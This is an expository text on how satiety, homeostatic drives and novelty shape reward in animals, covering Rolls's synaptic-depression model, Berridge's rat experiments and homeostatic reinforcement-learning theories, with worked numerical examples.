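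Variety makes people eat more only if the foods are noticeably different. People ate more when they received hazelnut, blackcurrant and orange yogurts in turn than when they received just one of them. Cherry, raspberry and strawberry yogurts that differed only in flavour had no such effect. But flavour alone was enough in a 1982 experiment with sandwiches of cream cheese that was salted, curried, or flavoured with lemon and saccharin. In another experiment that year, students ate more pasta when its shape changed from spaghetti to bows to hoops than when they had their favourite shape in every course. All the shapes supplied the same nutrients, so the students had no more nutritional need for the second shape than for the first.

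Embling and colleagues combined 39 comparisons from 30 studies and found that variety increased the amount people ate by about 0.4 standard deviations, a small to medium effect. The results varied greatly between studies, and neither the kind of variety nor the participants' age, sex or weight explained why. Many of the studies also had a high risk of bias, for example because some participants could guess the purpose or ate in groups. The direction of the effect is well supported, but its size in any particular meal is hard to predict.

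Sensory-specific satiety may not fully explain why people eat more when a meal is varied. *Effects of meal variety on expected satiation* points out that people often decide how much to eat before they start, and experiments on meal planning suggest that variety affects this decision too. A person who takes a larger helping because the plate holds several foods has not eaten any of them yet, so satiety during the meal cannot be the reason.

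### A model of satiety in the connections between neurons

Rolls and colleagues used the recordings from monkeys to work out where satiety arises.

1. The value neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex respond less to a food the monkey has eaten.
2. The same neurons still respond to another food, so they are not simply fatigued.
3. The taste and visual neurons that supply them with information go on firing as before, so the change does not happen earlier in the pathway.
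4. The remaining candidate is the synapses, the connections through which the input neurons act on the value neurons.

In their model, each food activates a different group of input neurons, but all groups connect to the same value neurons. An input neuron releases a chemical transmitter each time it fires. If it fires for several minutes, its supply runs low and it affects the value neurons less, a process called synaptic depression. A new food acts through other synapses, which still have a full supply.

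Averaged over many spikes, the amount of transmitter left, x, changes as follows:

dx/dt = (1 − x)/τ_D − X × r × x

Here x starts at 1, r is the number of spikes per second, X is the fraction of the remaining transmitter that each spike uses, and τ_D is the time constant for recovery. Rolls and colleagues set X at 0.0001 and τ_D at 2,000 seconds. With those values, an input firing steadily at 40 spikes a second has about 26% of its transmitter left after 400 seconds, while one firing at 10 spikes a second has about 70%. If the first input then stops firing for an hour, it recovers to about 88%. The equation therefore implies that a food should lose its value faster if it drives its inputs harder.

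The team simulated a network with 100 input neurons to test whether the idea would work with neurons that fire irregularly. Ten of them fired strongly for one reward and another ten for a second reward. The value neurons' response to the first reward declined over 400 seconds. They responded strongly again when the second reward replaced the first, and that response declined in the same way.

The model can also account for the yogurt results if similar foods share inputs. Suppose a meal of cherry yogurt leaves its ten inputs with 26% of their transmitter. A raspberry yogurt that shares eight of those inputs and has two fresh ones would start at about 41% of its full effect, so it would offer little relief. A food that shared none of these inputs would start at 100%.

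#### A brief boost at the start

Rewards can also gain value when an animal first receives them. One salted nut makes people want another, which the psychologist Donald Hebb described in 1949, and the smell of baking can make passers-by want bread. Rolls calls this incentive motivation. In the model it comes from facilitation, a faster process in the same synapses. Each spike leaves some calcium in the nerve terminal, which makes the next spike release more transmitter. The fraction released, u, changes as follows:

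du/dt = (U − u)/τ_F + U × r × (1 − u)

U is the resting level, which Rolls and colleagues set at 0.01, and τ_F is 1.5 seconds, in line with measurements from some parts of the cortex. A synapse's strength is its usual strength multiplied by x and u. In the simulation, the value neurons fired especially fast between about 2 and 8 seconds after a reward appeared, before the slow decline took over.

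The equation explains why this boost begins but not why it ends. An input firing at 40 spikes a second raises u from 0.01 to about 0.38 within a few seconds, and u stays there as long as the firing continues. Rolls and colleagues let facilitation work this way for only the first 5 seconds of the simulation. In a real brain, some other process would have to end the boost.

#### What the simulation leaves open

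The simulation shows that synaptic depression could produce reward-specific satiety. It doesn't show that this happens in monkeys, because the team chose X and τ_D to reproduce the known time course of satiety rather than measuring the synapses. The recordings support the model's premise that value neurons change their responses to one reward while their inputs do not, but they do not rule out every alternative. For example, other neurons might inhibit the value neurons only when the animal tastes the food it has just eaten.

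The model does not reproduce one observation that Rolls and colleagues describe. After a monkey has had enough of one food, a taste of a second food can slightly restore its interest in the first, but a little more of the first food removes that interest again. In the model, the second food acts through different synapses and cannot replenish the transmitter in the synapses for the first food.

Satiety may also change perception in people. In *Olfactory perceptual decision-making is biased by motivational state* (2021), volunteers smelled mixtures such as cinnamon bun with cedar, or pizza with pine, and judged whether food was the dominant smell. After a meal that matched one of the food odours, they were less likely to judge mixtures containing that odour as mainly food. The pattern of activity in olfactory brain regions also changed. But *The orbitofrontal cortex, food reward, body weight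 and obesity* cites evidence that satiety does not reduce activity in the primary olfactory cortex. Both results could be right, since the pattern can change while overall activity stays the same. If the inputs for smell do change during a meal, the third step of the argument is less secure for smell than for taste.

Satiety affects sensory processing at an earlier stage in rats than in primates. Rolls and colleagues therefore regard rats as a poor guide to how primate reward systems are organised, though they expect the same synaptic mechanism to operate in both.

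### Why animals need persistence as well

Satiety on its own would make an animal switch too often. Suppose food is worth 5 and water 4.9, and each unit the animal takes lowers the value of that reward by a tenth. After one unit of food, food is worth 4.5, so the animal goes to drink. After one unit of water, water is worth 4.41, so it goes back to eat, and it keeps alternating after every mouthful.

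This dithering is harmless when food and water are side by side. Rolls gives the example of an animal that has to walk half a mile between them. If the animal takes 20 units of food and 20 of water, and each walk carries a penalty of 5, the total penalty depends on how much it takes at each visit.

| Units taken per visit | Walks | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39 | 195 |
| 2 | 19 | 95 |
| 5 | 7 | 35 |
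| 10 | 3 | 15 |
| 20 | 1 | 5 |

Most of the saving comes from a little persistence. An animal that takes five units per visit instead of one saves 160, but going from ten units per visit to twenty saves only another 10 and leaves the animal without water for longer.

Incentive motivation can produce this persistence by raising the value of whatever the animal is already eating or drinking. If it adds 1 to the value of food during eating and to the value of water during drinking, the animal in the example would eat 3 units of food, then drink 6 units of water, then eat 8 more units of food. The visits get longer because the fixed boost becomes larger relative to both values as they fall.

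The boost in the 2025 simulation may be too brief to keep an animal feeding for long. Once an input stops firing, facilitation fades with a time constant of 1.5 seconds, so an animal that pauses for 5 seconds between mouthfuls would lose about 96% of it. This could stop an animal from turning away between one bite and the next, but it could hardly keep one at a food source for ten minutes. A slower process might work better, and Rolls and colleagues expect natural selection to have given each kind of reward its own time course. They present recordings of satiety but none of the early rise in value.

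An animal could also avoid dithering by subtracting the effort of the walk before it chooses, but it would have to compare that effort with everything it expected to consume on arrival. If the effort counts as 5 and a single unit of water is worth 4.9, the walk is not worth making for one unit but is well worth making for ten. Incentive motivation doesn't require this forecast, but a boost of fixed size will be too small when water is far away and unnecessary when it is within reach.

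### Do punishers satiate?

Rolls and colleagues state that almost all reward systems have both reward-specific satiety and incentive motivation, and that no punishment system has either. This makes evolutionary sense because an animal's tenth mouthful of food usually adds less to its fitness than the first, while its tenth burn may do just as much damage as the first.

Most of the direct evidence on rewards comes from food and drink. Rolls and colleagues propose that social and sexual rewards work the same way, each at its own pace, but their model and the recordings behind it do not test this. The effect varies greatly even among drinks, as the monkeys' preference for blackcurrant juice shows.

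#### A food that stops being pleasant

A sated animal might refuse a food because the food is no longer rewarding or because it has become a punisher. Berridge's second experiment tested these two explanations in 11 rats. A pump delivered milk or sugar solution into each rat's mouth until the rat rejected it twice in quick succession. The rats swallowed about 30 ml on average, which Berridge compares to a 75 kg person drinking 7 litres.

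One minute after the second rejection, the rats made fewer liking reactions to both liquids, whichever they had drunk. Their liking for sugar fell further after filling up on sugar than after filling up on milk. The same comparison for milk showed a difference too small to be reliable. The rats did not gape or shake their heads more than before in either case. In the earlier experiment, neither hunger nor a full stomach changed their aversive reactions, even to a mixture of sugar and bitter quinine.

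Berridge concluded that satiety reduces pleasure without producing aversion, and results from monkeys agree. Pastor-Bernier and colleagues found that adding more of a juice the monkeys were sated on still made a bundle more attractive, so none of the juices they tested had acquired a negative value. In earlier work, by contrast, monkeys needed extra reward to accept lemon juice, yogurt and salt water.

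There are good reasons to doubt that ordinary satiety turns food into a punisher. Cabanac and Lafrance reported in 1990 that rats with glucose in their stomachs showed more aversion to sweetness, but they counted liquid dripping from the mouth as an aversive reaction, and Berridge pointed out that an anaesthetised rat would also drip. Filling the stomach through a tube may also make a rat feel ill. In Berridge's own work, strong aversion appeared in 2 of 92 trials after tube feeding and never after the rats fed themselves. However, a method that counts only active movements might miss mild dislike.

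This evidence supports separate systems for reward and punishment, but it does not show that punishers never satiate, because Berridge sated the rats with food rather than quinine. An experiment could test this by presenting one punisher repeatedly and measuring whether it becomes less aversive while other punishers remain as aversive as before.

#### Getting used to pain and stress

If Rolls's claim means that repetition never weakens a punisher, it is wrong, because animals become less responsive to some punishers. To prepare the rats for tube feeding, Berridge gave them 6, 8 and then 10 ml on successive days so that they would get used to the handling and the stretching of the stomach. Rats confined in a narrow tube every day release less stress hormone as the days pass. People who receive the same painful heat daily for a week or so come to rate it as less painful.

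Habituation can also be specific to one kind of stress. A rat used to confinement still reacts strongly to a new stressor, much as a monkey that is full of glucose still wants blackcurrant juice. Satiety and habituation differ most clearly in timing and cause. A food loses value within minutes because the animal has had enough of it, and regains that value by the next meal. Habituation to stress usually builds up over days and can last much longer, and it probably depends on the animal learning that the stressor does it no serious harm. Habituation also has its own evolutionary explanation, since an animal that kept reacting to every harmless disturbance would waste time and energy.

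Repetition can also make a punisher worse. When brief pulses of painful heat follow one another closely, each can hurt more than the last, even at the same temperature. This resembles the early rise in a reward's value, though Rolls and colleagues say punishment systems have no such rise. Unlike a growing reward, which keeps the animal at its source, growing pain drives the animal away.

The evidence better fits a narrower form of the claim: food becomes unrewarding for a few hours when an animal has had enough of it, but no known punisher becomes acceptable in the same way. An injured animal still needs to avoid further injury, whereas one that has just eaten has no immediate need for more food.

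### When variety never runs out

Reward-specific satiety leads animals to eat a range of foods, and so to get a range of nutrients, without knowing what any of them contains. This works best when only a few foods are available at once and those that look and taste different also differ in their nutrients. A modern buffet offers many foods at once, and differences in their look and taste don't reliably match differences in their nutrients.

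Suppose each food on a buffet is worth 5 at first, loses a tenth of its value with each unit eaten, and stops being worth eating when its value falls below 2. A diner would eat 9 units of a single food, or 27 units of three foods if there were no general satiety. The increase in real meals is much smaller. *Effects of meal variety on expected satiation* gives an estimate of 29% for people and about 25% for other animals. General satiety therefore prevents most of the extra eating, which fits Berridge's finding that a full stomach reduced rats' liking more than satiety specific to the food did.

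Cunningham, Roe and colleagues (2023), in *Variety and portion size combine to increase food intake*, gave women either three bowls of their favourite dish or three different dishes, totalling 450 or 600 g. In one experiment, 42 women received all the dishes together; in another, 49 received them in successive courses. Variety and larger portions both increased the amount the women ate, and the effects combined. When the dishes came in courses, the women's liking for what they had eaten fell less at the varied meals, although they had eaten more.

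*How the Sea Salt Chocolate Cookie Became a Thing* (2026) suggests that contrasting flavours within one food, such as salt and chocolate, provide "micro-variety" that delays satiety. The idea fits the experiments on varied meals, but those experiments compared separate foods or courses. The contrasts within one cookie may be too brief or too familiar to have the same effect.

Whether the extra eating does harm depends on the food. Embling and colleagues cite growing evidence that people with more varied diets have higher body weight and more body fat, when fruit and vegetables are not counted as part of that variety. Other researchers have used variety to get children to eat more fruit and vegetables, and to help older people with reduced appetites eat enough.

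## Rewards computed from bodily needs

In the examples so far, food started at 5 and water at 4 only because the numbers were convenient. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, proposed a way to calculate such numbers from the state of the body. Their theory starts from homeostasis, the process by which an animal keeps its temperature, blood sugar, salt and other internal variables within narrow limits. Each variable has a set point, which is its ideal level, and the animal's drive is the distance between its current state and all the set points together:

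D = (|d₁|ⁿ + |d₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/m)

Here d₁ and d₂ are the distances of the first and second variables from their set points, and n and m are constants. The reward for an outcome is the drive before it minus the drive after it, so anything that moves the body further from its set points is a punisher.

The psychologist Clark Hull argued in 1943 that animals act to reduce their drives, and this view dominated psychology for the next two decades. It could not easily explain why an animal works for a light that predicts food, since the light itself doesn't reduce any drive. Keramati and Gutkin use drive reduction as the reward in reinforcement learning, which passes value back from the food to the light.

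### A worked example with hunger and thirst

When n and m are both 2, the drive is a straight-line distance. An animal that is 6 units short of food and 2 units short of water has a drive of √(36 + 4), or 6.32. Two units of food reduce the drive to √(16 + 4), or 4.47, which gives a reward of 1.85. Two units of water would reduce it only to 6, for a reward of 0.32. The table continues the calculation for an animal that keeps eating.

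| Short of food | Short of water | Drive | Two units of food earn | Two units of water earn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 6.32 | 1.85 | 0.32 |
| 4 | 2 | 4.47 | 1.64 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 2 | 2.83 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 0 | 2 | 2.00 | −0.83 | 2.00 |

After two meals, food and water are equally rewarding. After a third meal, more food is punishing, and a drink of water has a reward of 2.00, six times its starting value. The animal is no thirstier than before, but hunger is no longer suppressing the value of water.

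The calculation still depends on choices, including the values of n and m, although nobody had to choose a starting value for food or water or decide how fast it should fall. If n and m were both 1, two units of either would give a reward of 2 at the start, and the animal would have no reason to eat first. If n were 4 and m were 2, the food would give a reward of 19.73 and the water 0.22, a ratio of about 90 to 1 instead of 6 to 1.

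The units matter just as much. Suppose a physiologist measures water in units a quarter of the size, so that the same thirst is a shortage of 8 and the same drink supplies all 8. The drive is then 10, and the reward is 1.06 for the food and 4 for the drink. The animal should now drink first, even though its body hasn't changed.

The theory therefore requires calibrating the units, exponents and set points instead of the rewards. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that evolution determines the exponents and set points. The best units would presumably be those in which equal drives mean equal losses of fitness, but finding them requires the same knowledge of harms and benefits as setting the rewards directly.

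Keramati and Gutkin also suggest that drive may correspond to how rarely members of a species are in a given internal state. A state 100 times rarer than another would have a drive 4.6 higher (the natural logarithm of 100) regardless of the units used, which would make drive measurable in principle. However, rare states are not always harmful, and some may be rare only because animals work hard to avoid them.

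### Why seeking reward keeps the body stable

If D₀ is the drive at the start and D₁, D₂ and so on are the drives after each step, the discounted total of rewards is

(D₀ − D₁) + γ(D₁ − D₂) + γ²(D₂ − D₃) + …

Each later drive appears twice, once as the end of one step and once, discounted, as the start of the next. Collecting the terms gives

total reward = D₀ − (1 − γ) × (D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The animal cannot change D₀, and 1 − γ is positive whenever it discounts the future, so the behaviour that earns the most reward also keeps the discounted total of drives lowest.

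Suppose the animal in the table can take one portion at a time and γ is 0.9. If it eats three portions and then drinks, its discounted drives add up to 8.64 and its rewards to 5.46. If it drinks first, the drives add up to 11.22 and the rewards to 5.20. Without discounting, both orders would earn 6.32, because total reward would depend only on the first and last states. An animal could then nearly starve and return to its original state without losing any reward overall.

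Keramati and Gutkin conclude that animals have to discount future rewards to stay stable. This holds for an agent rewarded for *changes* in drive. But an agent penalized at every step by the amount of its current drive would avoid the long detour without discounting, so the argument does not establish that discounting evolved to keep animals stable.

### What the theory explains

When n is greater than m and m is greater than 1, the drive function reproduces four familiar patterns:

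- Larger portions are more rewarding, as long as they do not overshoot the set point.
- Food is more rewarding to a hungrier animal.
- An unrelated need reduces the value of food. Calcium deprivation, for example, reduces an animal's appetite for phosphorus, and hunger inhibits sexual behaviour.
- The animal avoids risk, preferring a certain portion to a gamble with the same average.

The straight-line distance in the worked example does not quite meet these conditions, because n and m are equal. An animal with no other need would get a reward of 2 from two units of food whether it was short of 10 units or only 2. With n at 4 and m at 2, the same food would give a reward of 36 if the animal was short of 10 units and 4 if it was short of 2.

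Risk aversion can reduce fitness. Suppose a small bird must gain 4 units of food by dusk or die, and can have either 2 units for certain or an even chance of 4 or nothing. With n = 4 and m = 2, the certain food gives a reward of 12 and the gamble gives an average of 8, so the bird takes the certain food and dies. A reward based on reproductive value would favour the gamble, because only the gamble gives the bird a chance of surviving.

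In *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, a review of the theory and its descendants, Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025) add that these agents are averse to losses. The curve of the drive function makes a loss count for more than an equal gain, by an amount that depends on the exponents. For the animal short of 6 units of food and 2 of water, losing two units of food has 1.04 times the effect of gaining two when n and m are both 2, and 1.41 times when n is 4 and m is 2. Keramati and Gutkin had been more cautious. They listed people's different attitudes to risk for gains and for losses among the patterns their drive function could not yet explain.

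#### Acting before the need arises

Hull's theory made it especially hard to explain why animals respond to a need they do not yet have. In one experiment, animals received a daily injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature, shortly after a distinctive cue. Over eight days the fall in temperature gradually disappeared. On the ninth day the experimenters gave the cue without the alcohol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal because they had learned to warm themselves in advance.

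When the cue appears, warming up moves the animal away from its set point and so increases its drive. Keramati and Gutkin's simulated agents learned to warm up anyway, because the sum of rewards and penalties over the following day was higher than if they had done nothing. The theory also predicts that animals can learn arbitrary actions for the same purpose, such as pressing a lever for warmth when a signal predicts cold.

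Yoshida and colleagues extend this reasoning to variables that affect one another. During an infection, a fever moves body temperature away from its set point but helps return the immune system to normal. An agent that minimised its total future drive could therefore accept the fever.

#### Staying away from dangerous states

An animal cannot learn from experience that a body temperature of 45 °C is fatal. In another simulation, an agent started 30 units from its set point without knowing which direction was better, and moved one unit at a time. It learned from each step, and because it was unlikely to take many steps in the same direction by chance, it usually turned back before going far. In a million trials, it never went more than 40 units from the set point. Among 100,000 agents that each ran for 1,500 trials, the furthest any went from the set point was 61 units.

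The limit resulted from small steps and early learning. The agents had no information about what level would be fatal, and if 35 units had been fatal, some agents would have died. An animal that can fall off a cliff in one step also needs inborn punishers or some other warning.

### Bodies that run down and bodies that move

Laurencon, Ségerie and colleagues (2021), in *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents*, objected that the original theory let an agent reach its set point once and then do nothing more. Some of the 2014 simulations included a body that used up its food, but the formal theory did not require one. In their version, time is continuous, the agent's reserves fall even while it rests, and excessive fatigue forces it to sleep. The agent has to learn how its own body works as well as where the resources are. Seeking reward is still equivalent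 to reducing drive.

An earlier model by Konidaris and Barto gave each drive a priority weight, which was larger for resources that were hard to find. Laurencon and colleagues left these weights out because an agent that learns where resources are can allow for scarcity in its plans. If water is far away, for example, the agent can learn to set out before it is very thirsty, so the designer does not have to make water more rewarding.

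Other researchers have given the agents simulated bodies with limbs. Yoshida and colleagues report that such agents learn to move their whole bodies purely as a side effect of regulating their internal state, since they have to reach food to eat it. *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)* (2024) describes a comparison from this work in which agents rewarded simply for capturing food failed to keep their internal state balanced. A fixed reward for food sets no point at which the agent should stop eating. Homeostatic rewards have since worked on physical robots, and *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* applies them to nutrition over long periods.

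### One learner or one for each need

An agent that learns only from its total drive, a single number, loses information about individual needs. If a trip reduces hunger by 3 and increases thirst by 3, and the two changes cancel in the total, the agent learns that the trip was worth nothing. It does not learn that the place is a good source of food, which would be useful when it is hungry but not thirsty.

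In *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), Dulberg, Dubey, Berwian and Cohen gave each need its own learner, which was rewarded only for that need's variable. The learners competed to select the agent's next action. Compared with a single learner pursuing all the needs, these modular agents kept their internal variables closer to their set points in complex environments, adapted better when the environment changed, and lost less performance as the number of needs grew. They also explored without any added incentive, because the learner for an unmet need gained influence and led the agent to places where the other learners would not have led it.

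Separate learners can also interfere with each other when their values are added to choose an action. Suppose food, water and shelter each lie one step from a central clearing, in different directions, and each is worth 10 on arrival. With γ at 0.9, the food learner values going to the food at 10. The other two learners each value that move at 8.1, because the agent would have to return through the clearing before reaching water or shelter. All three learners value waiting one step at 9, since each computes its values as if it alone will choose the next step. Going to the food therefore totals 26.2, and waiting totals 27. The totals are the same for water and shelter, so the agent stays in the clearing. It leaves only when one reward is worth more than 1.8 times each of the others.

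The problem disappears if every learner predicts what will happen under the agent's actual behaviour rather than under the behaviour it would prefer. *Reward Bases* (Millidge, Song and colleagues, 2024) proposes such a model.

#### Reweighting values as needs change

In the reward bases model, an animal learns a separate value for each type of reward, such as food or water, and multiplies each one by its current need:

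V = m₁V₁ + m₂V₂ + …

V₁ might be the food the animal can expect from a place, and m₁ its current hunger. When its hunger changes, the total changes immediately, without further learning.

Millidge and colleagues support this with an experiment in which rats learned that one lever signalled pleasant sugar water and another signalled extremely unpleasant salt water. The experimenters then put the rats into a state resembling severe salt deprivation, which the rats had never experienced. The rats immediately approached the salt lever. Ordinary reinforcement learning cannot explain this, because the lever's stored value was still low and would have risen only after the rats tasted the salt again. With separate values, a lever with a salt value of 3 is worth −3 to a rat whose weight for salt is −1, and is worth 6 as soon as the weight becomes 2.

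Dopamine responses can adjust just as quickly. In *Value-Driven Adaptations of Mesolimbic Dopamine Release*, Robke, Arbab and colleagues (2024) found that a food cue released less dopamine in rats that had eaten their fill, even before they had experienced the cue and the food together again.

If the brain learns separate values, it should also have separate prediction errors. Millidge and colleagues looked for them in Lak and colleagues' recordings of 19 dopamine neurons in one monkey, made while it saw pictures that signalled different amounts of juice or banana. The monkey's two favourite rewards were the largest helping of each. If all the neurons carried the same overall signal, those that responded strongly to the picture for one of these rewards should have responded strongly to the picture for the other, but the correlation was close to zero. One neuron fired below its resting rate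 in response to the picture for the large helping of banana. The responses of 7 of the 19 neurons depended reliably on the type of reward as well as its value.

Most of the neurons responded to a mixture of the two rewards, and at least one followed the monkey's overall preferences regardless of reward type. This resembles Rolls's account of specific rewards on a shared scale more than a single currency, though a single currency could still exist elsewhere in the brain. Millidge and colleagues acknowledge that nineteen neurons from one animal can't settle the question.

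The model needs less memory than a rival method, the successor representation, which adapts to new rewards by storing how often each situation leads to every other. In a world of 36 squares, the successor representation stores 1,296 numbers, while the model stores 108, one value per square for each of three rewards. Millidge and colleagues found that the two methods performed about equally well.

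The saving reduces accuracy. The learned values describe the rewards the animal can expect if it keeps behaving as it did while learning. A rat that had always avoided the salt lever might therefore underestimate what it could gain by going there repeatedly. The weights also assume that each unit is worth as much as the last. For the animal short of 6 units of food and 2 of water, the first morsel of food reduces the drive by 0.95 per unit. Multiplying by this weight gives a reward of 1.90 for two units, close to the true 1.85. For ten units it gives 9.49, but the true reward is also 1.85, because the animal would end up 4 units over its set point for food.

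Another difficulty is that animals seem to learn less about rewards they don't need at the time. Fish that encountered a stimulus while hungry later chose it more often than an equally palatable one they had encountered while full. Millidge and colleagues account for this by multiplying the prediction error by the current need, following earlier work on how the body's state affects learning. But the salt-deprived rats switched to salt as soon as they needed it, which they could not have done if they had learned nothing about it beforehand. They may have learned about the salt because it was so unpleasant.

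### Food on the tongue and food in the stomach

Rolls argues that the taste of food, rather than the reduction of a drive, rewards an animal, and that hunger determines how rewarding the taste is. A drop of food on the tongue is a powerful reward even though it hardly changes the body's reserves. Food placed directly in the stomach does change them but is only slightly rewarding, as is switching off the neurons that signal hunger.

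*Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* describes several experiments that support this. In some, rats that could press a bar to send nutrients directly into their stomachs did not press it at all. In others, they pressed it but took in only about 30% of the calories they would normally have eaten. Hungry rats ran to a place where they could drink milk, but walked slowly to one where they expected it to be delivered to their stomachs.

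Keramati and Gutkin reply that the animal uses taste to estimate how much a food will reduce its needs, and receives the reward for that estimated reduction immediately, before its drive falls. The body then changes according to what the food actually contains. Food that bypasses the mouth produces no reward because the animal has no taste on which to base an estimate.

They tested this against an experiment that David McFarland published in 1969. Thirsty birds learned to peck a green key for water. The green key then stopped working, and a new yellow key delivered water to the mouth in one group and to the stomach in the other. The first group started pecking the yellow key, then pecked it less as their thirst faded. The second group never adopted it. Yet when McFarland delivered different proportions of the water by each route, the birds stopped after the same total amount. Water in the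 stomach satisfied their thirst without rewarding them for obtaining it.

The simulated agents behaved in the same way, but Keramati and Gutkin had set the estimate for water in the stomach at zero, so the simulation could hardly have produced a different result. Better evidence comes from an experiment in which rats would not press a bar for saccharin alone or for nutrients in the stomach alone, but learned to press it for both together. We would expect this if rats correct their estimates by experience, because they would learn that saccharin alone brings no nourishment, and nutrients delivered to the stomach have no taste from which they could predict it.

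An estimate of zero is probably too low, since some rats work a little for food delivered directly to the stomach. Yoshida and colleagues also cite Grove and colleagues, who separated the effects of drinking from those of absorbing the fluid and found that mice can learn to prefer fluids that rehydrate them better.

The reply answers the objection by changing the theory considerably. The immediate reward is now a prediction triggered by taste, which is close to what Rolls proposes, but the two accounts still differ on what determines its size. Rolls proposes that genes set how rewarding each taste is and that hunger scales it. In Keramati and Gutkin's theory, the size of the reward should match how much the food will benefit the body, and the proof that seeking reward keeps the body stable holds only if estimates of that benefit are right on average.

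Wrong estimates can cause overeating. Keramati and Gutkin model very palatable food by adding a bonus, T, to its drive-reduction reward. When the drive is the squared distance from the set point and each portion supplies K units of nourishment, the agent behaves as if its set point were T/(2K) units higher. A bonus of 8 raises the apparent set point by 2 units if each portion supplies 2 units, but by only 1 if each supplies 4. For the same bonus, less nourishing food therefore causes a larger overshoot.

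### Learning what a food is good for

Researchers can study appetites for a missing nutrient to test whether changes in the body can create a reward. An animal short of a vitamin may at first ignore a food that contains it, and start to choose its flavour only after eating the food and recovering somewhat.

Taste alone can't explain the change, because the food tastes the same before and after. The animal must have learned to value the flavour because its body improved, so reducing a need can affect learning even though it is a weak reward by itself. This fits the idea that the animal corrects its estimate of how much the food restores. If a portion restores 2 units of the vitamin, and the animal starts from an estimate of zero and corrects half its error after each meal, it will expect 1 unit after the first meal and 1.5 after the second.

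What the animal learns is less clear. Rolls suggests that it associates the flavour with a general improvement in its condition, whereas Keramati and Gutkin have it estimate how much the food changes each variable. An experimenter could distinguish these by making rats short of one vitamin and curing them with one flavour, then repeating this with a second vitamin and flavour. If the rats were later short of only the first vitamin, those that had learned specific estimates would choose the first flavour, while those that had learned only a general association would have no reason to prefer it.

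Salt works differently, since the deprived rats approached the salt lever before they had ever benefited from salt. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* applies the drive theory to this appetite by treating the taste of salt as an estimate of its effect on the body. Animals seem to have evolved this estimate, whereas they seem to learn about most vitamins from experience.

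### Goals as set points

Keramati and Gutkin limited their theory to rewards that affect quantities the body needs to keep at a certain level, which excludes money. Juechems and Summerfield proposed in 2019 that people can also create set points for themselves. Under this proposal, someone who has £400 and wants £1,000 finds a £100 payment rewarding because it reduces the distance to the goal from £600 to £500.

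This would explain why the same £100 matters more to someone who is saving for something than to someone who is not. But the drive function treats an excess as just as bad as a shortage, so a person who reached a goal of £1,000 and then received another £100 would be punished by it. Most people do not react that way, so a goal of this kind needs a drive that counts only shortfalls.

People can also change their goals, but they can't choose a new target for their body temperature. The saver could reduce the distance to zero by deciding that £400 was enough. If that counted as a reward, people could get rewards by lowering their goals instead of earning money. Something other than distance from the goal must therefore determine which goals are worth having. The proposal also doesn't specify how large the reward for reaching one goal should be compared with another.

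Social set points have more biological support. Yoshida and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which Liu and colleagues found a circuit in the mouse hypothalamus that regulates contact with other mice, much as neighbouring circuits regulate eating and drinking. Hunger also alters helping and parental behaviour, as the theory would predict if these needs share a drive with the need for food. Novelty is harder to explain this way, because animals often explore when they lack nothing, and it isn't obvious which internal variable a new object would restore.

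## Novelty as a reward

Monkeys will look at a familiar object if doing so brings a new one into view, so by the behavioural definition the new object is a reward. Designers can produce similar behaviour in an artificial agent with a novelty bonus, which is extra reward for whatever the agent has rarely or never encountered.

Novelty depends only on how often the animal or agent has met something before. Other motives can also lead to exploration:

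- Curiosity, in the narrow sense used here, is a reward for learning. It lasts as long as there is more to find out, even about something familiar.
- Surprise is a reward for prediction error, here about anything the agent observes and not only about reward.
- Random exploration, such as a softmax rule produces, needs no extra reward and takes no account of how familiar an option is.
- Boredom makes an unchanging situation unpleasant. It drives an animal away from what it is doing, but not towards anything in particular.

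An agent rewarded for surprise would keep rolling a die, because even the thousandth roll is unpredictable, though it is not novel and the agent learns nothing from it. A rat may still be learning a maze it has run fifty times, even though the maze is no longer new.

Satiety also makes an animal switch to something else, but only by lowering the value of what it has just received. Suppose a monkey has eaten bananas until they are worth 2 to it. Figs, which it knows well, are worth 4, and it expects a fruit it has never tasted to be worth 4 too. Satiety gives the monkey a reason to leave the bananas but no reason to prefer the new fruit to the figs. A novelty bonus of 0.5 would raise the new fruit's value to 4.5, and the monkey would choose it.

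### Why new things attract animals

Rolls includes novel stimuli among the primary rewards because they lead animals to explore the full range of possibilities open to them. Genes may make a hundred things rewarding, but an animal can't seek out a reward it has never encountered.

Suppose an animal gets 3 units of food an hour at a patch it knows. Nine in ten unknown patches yield 1 unit an hour and the tenth yields 8, so an unknown patch yields 1.7 on average. An animal that considered only the next hour would never leave. If it spent ten hours trying ten new patches, it would get 13 fewer units on average than if it had stayed, but it would have a 65% chance of finding a patch that gave it an extra 5 units an hour from then on. On average, the animal gains more than it loses by searching if it has more than about four hours left to use what it finds.

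An animal could in principle work this out, but a reward for novelty motivates it to search without doing the calculation. This makes Rolls's explanation plausible, and it fits simulations in which rewards for exploring arise through selection. This reasoning does not settle how large the reward should be, because some unknown patches contain predators and some unknown foods are poisonous.

### Fear of the new

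Many animals avoid unfamiliar food, a tendency called food neophobia. Omnivores face a conflict between trying new foods and avoiding them, which the psychologist Paul Rozin called the omnivore's dilemma. An omnivore can get nutrients from many sources, but only if it risks trying them.

Rats reduce the risk of eating a new food by trying a small amount first. According to *Food Neophobia in Wild Rats (Rattus norvegicus) Inhabiting a Changeable Environment*, a rat stretches its neck towards the food, touches it with its whiskers and sniffs. It then eats a little and moves away. If it becomes ill within several hours, it avoids that food afterwards; otherwise, it eats more on later visits.

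In a hypothetical example, a new food has a 95% chance of being safe and a 5% chance of being poisonous. Discovering a safe food adds 20 to the rat's future rewards. If the food is poisonous, a full meal subtracts 500 and a nibble subtracts 10. On average, a full meal is worth 0.95 × 20 − 0.05 × 500 = −6, a nibble is worth 0.95 × 20 − 0.05 × 10 = 18.5, and avoiding the food is worth 0. The rat therefore does best if it is attracted enough to taste the food and wary enough to stop after a nibble. This method fails if a nibble can kill the rat or is too small to make it ill.

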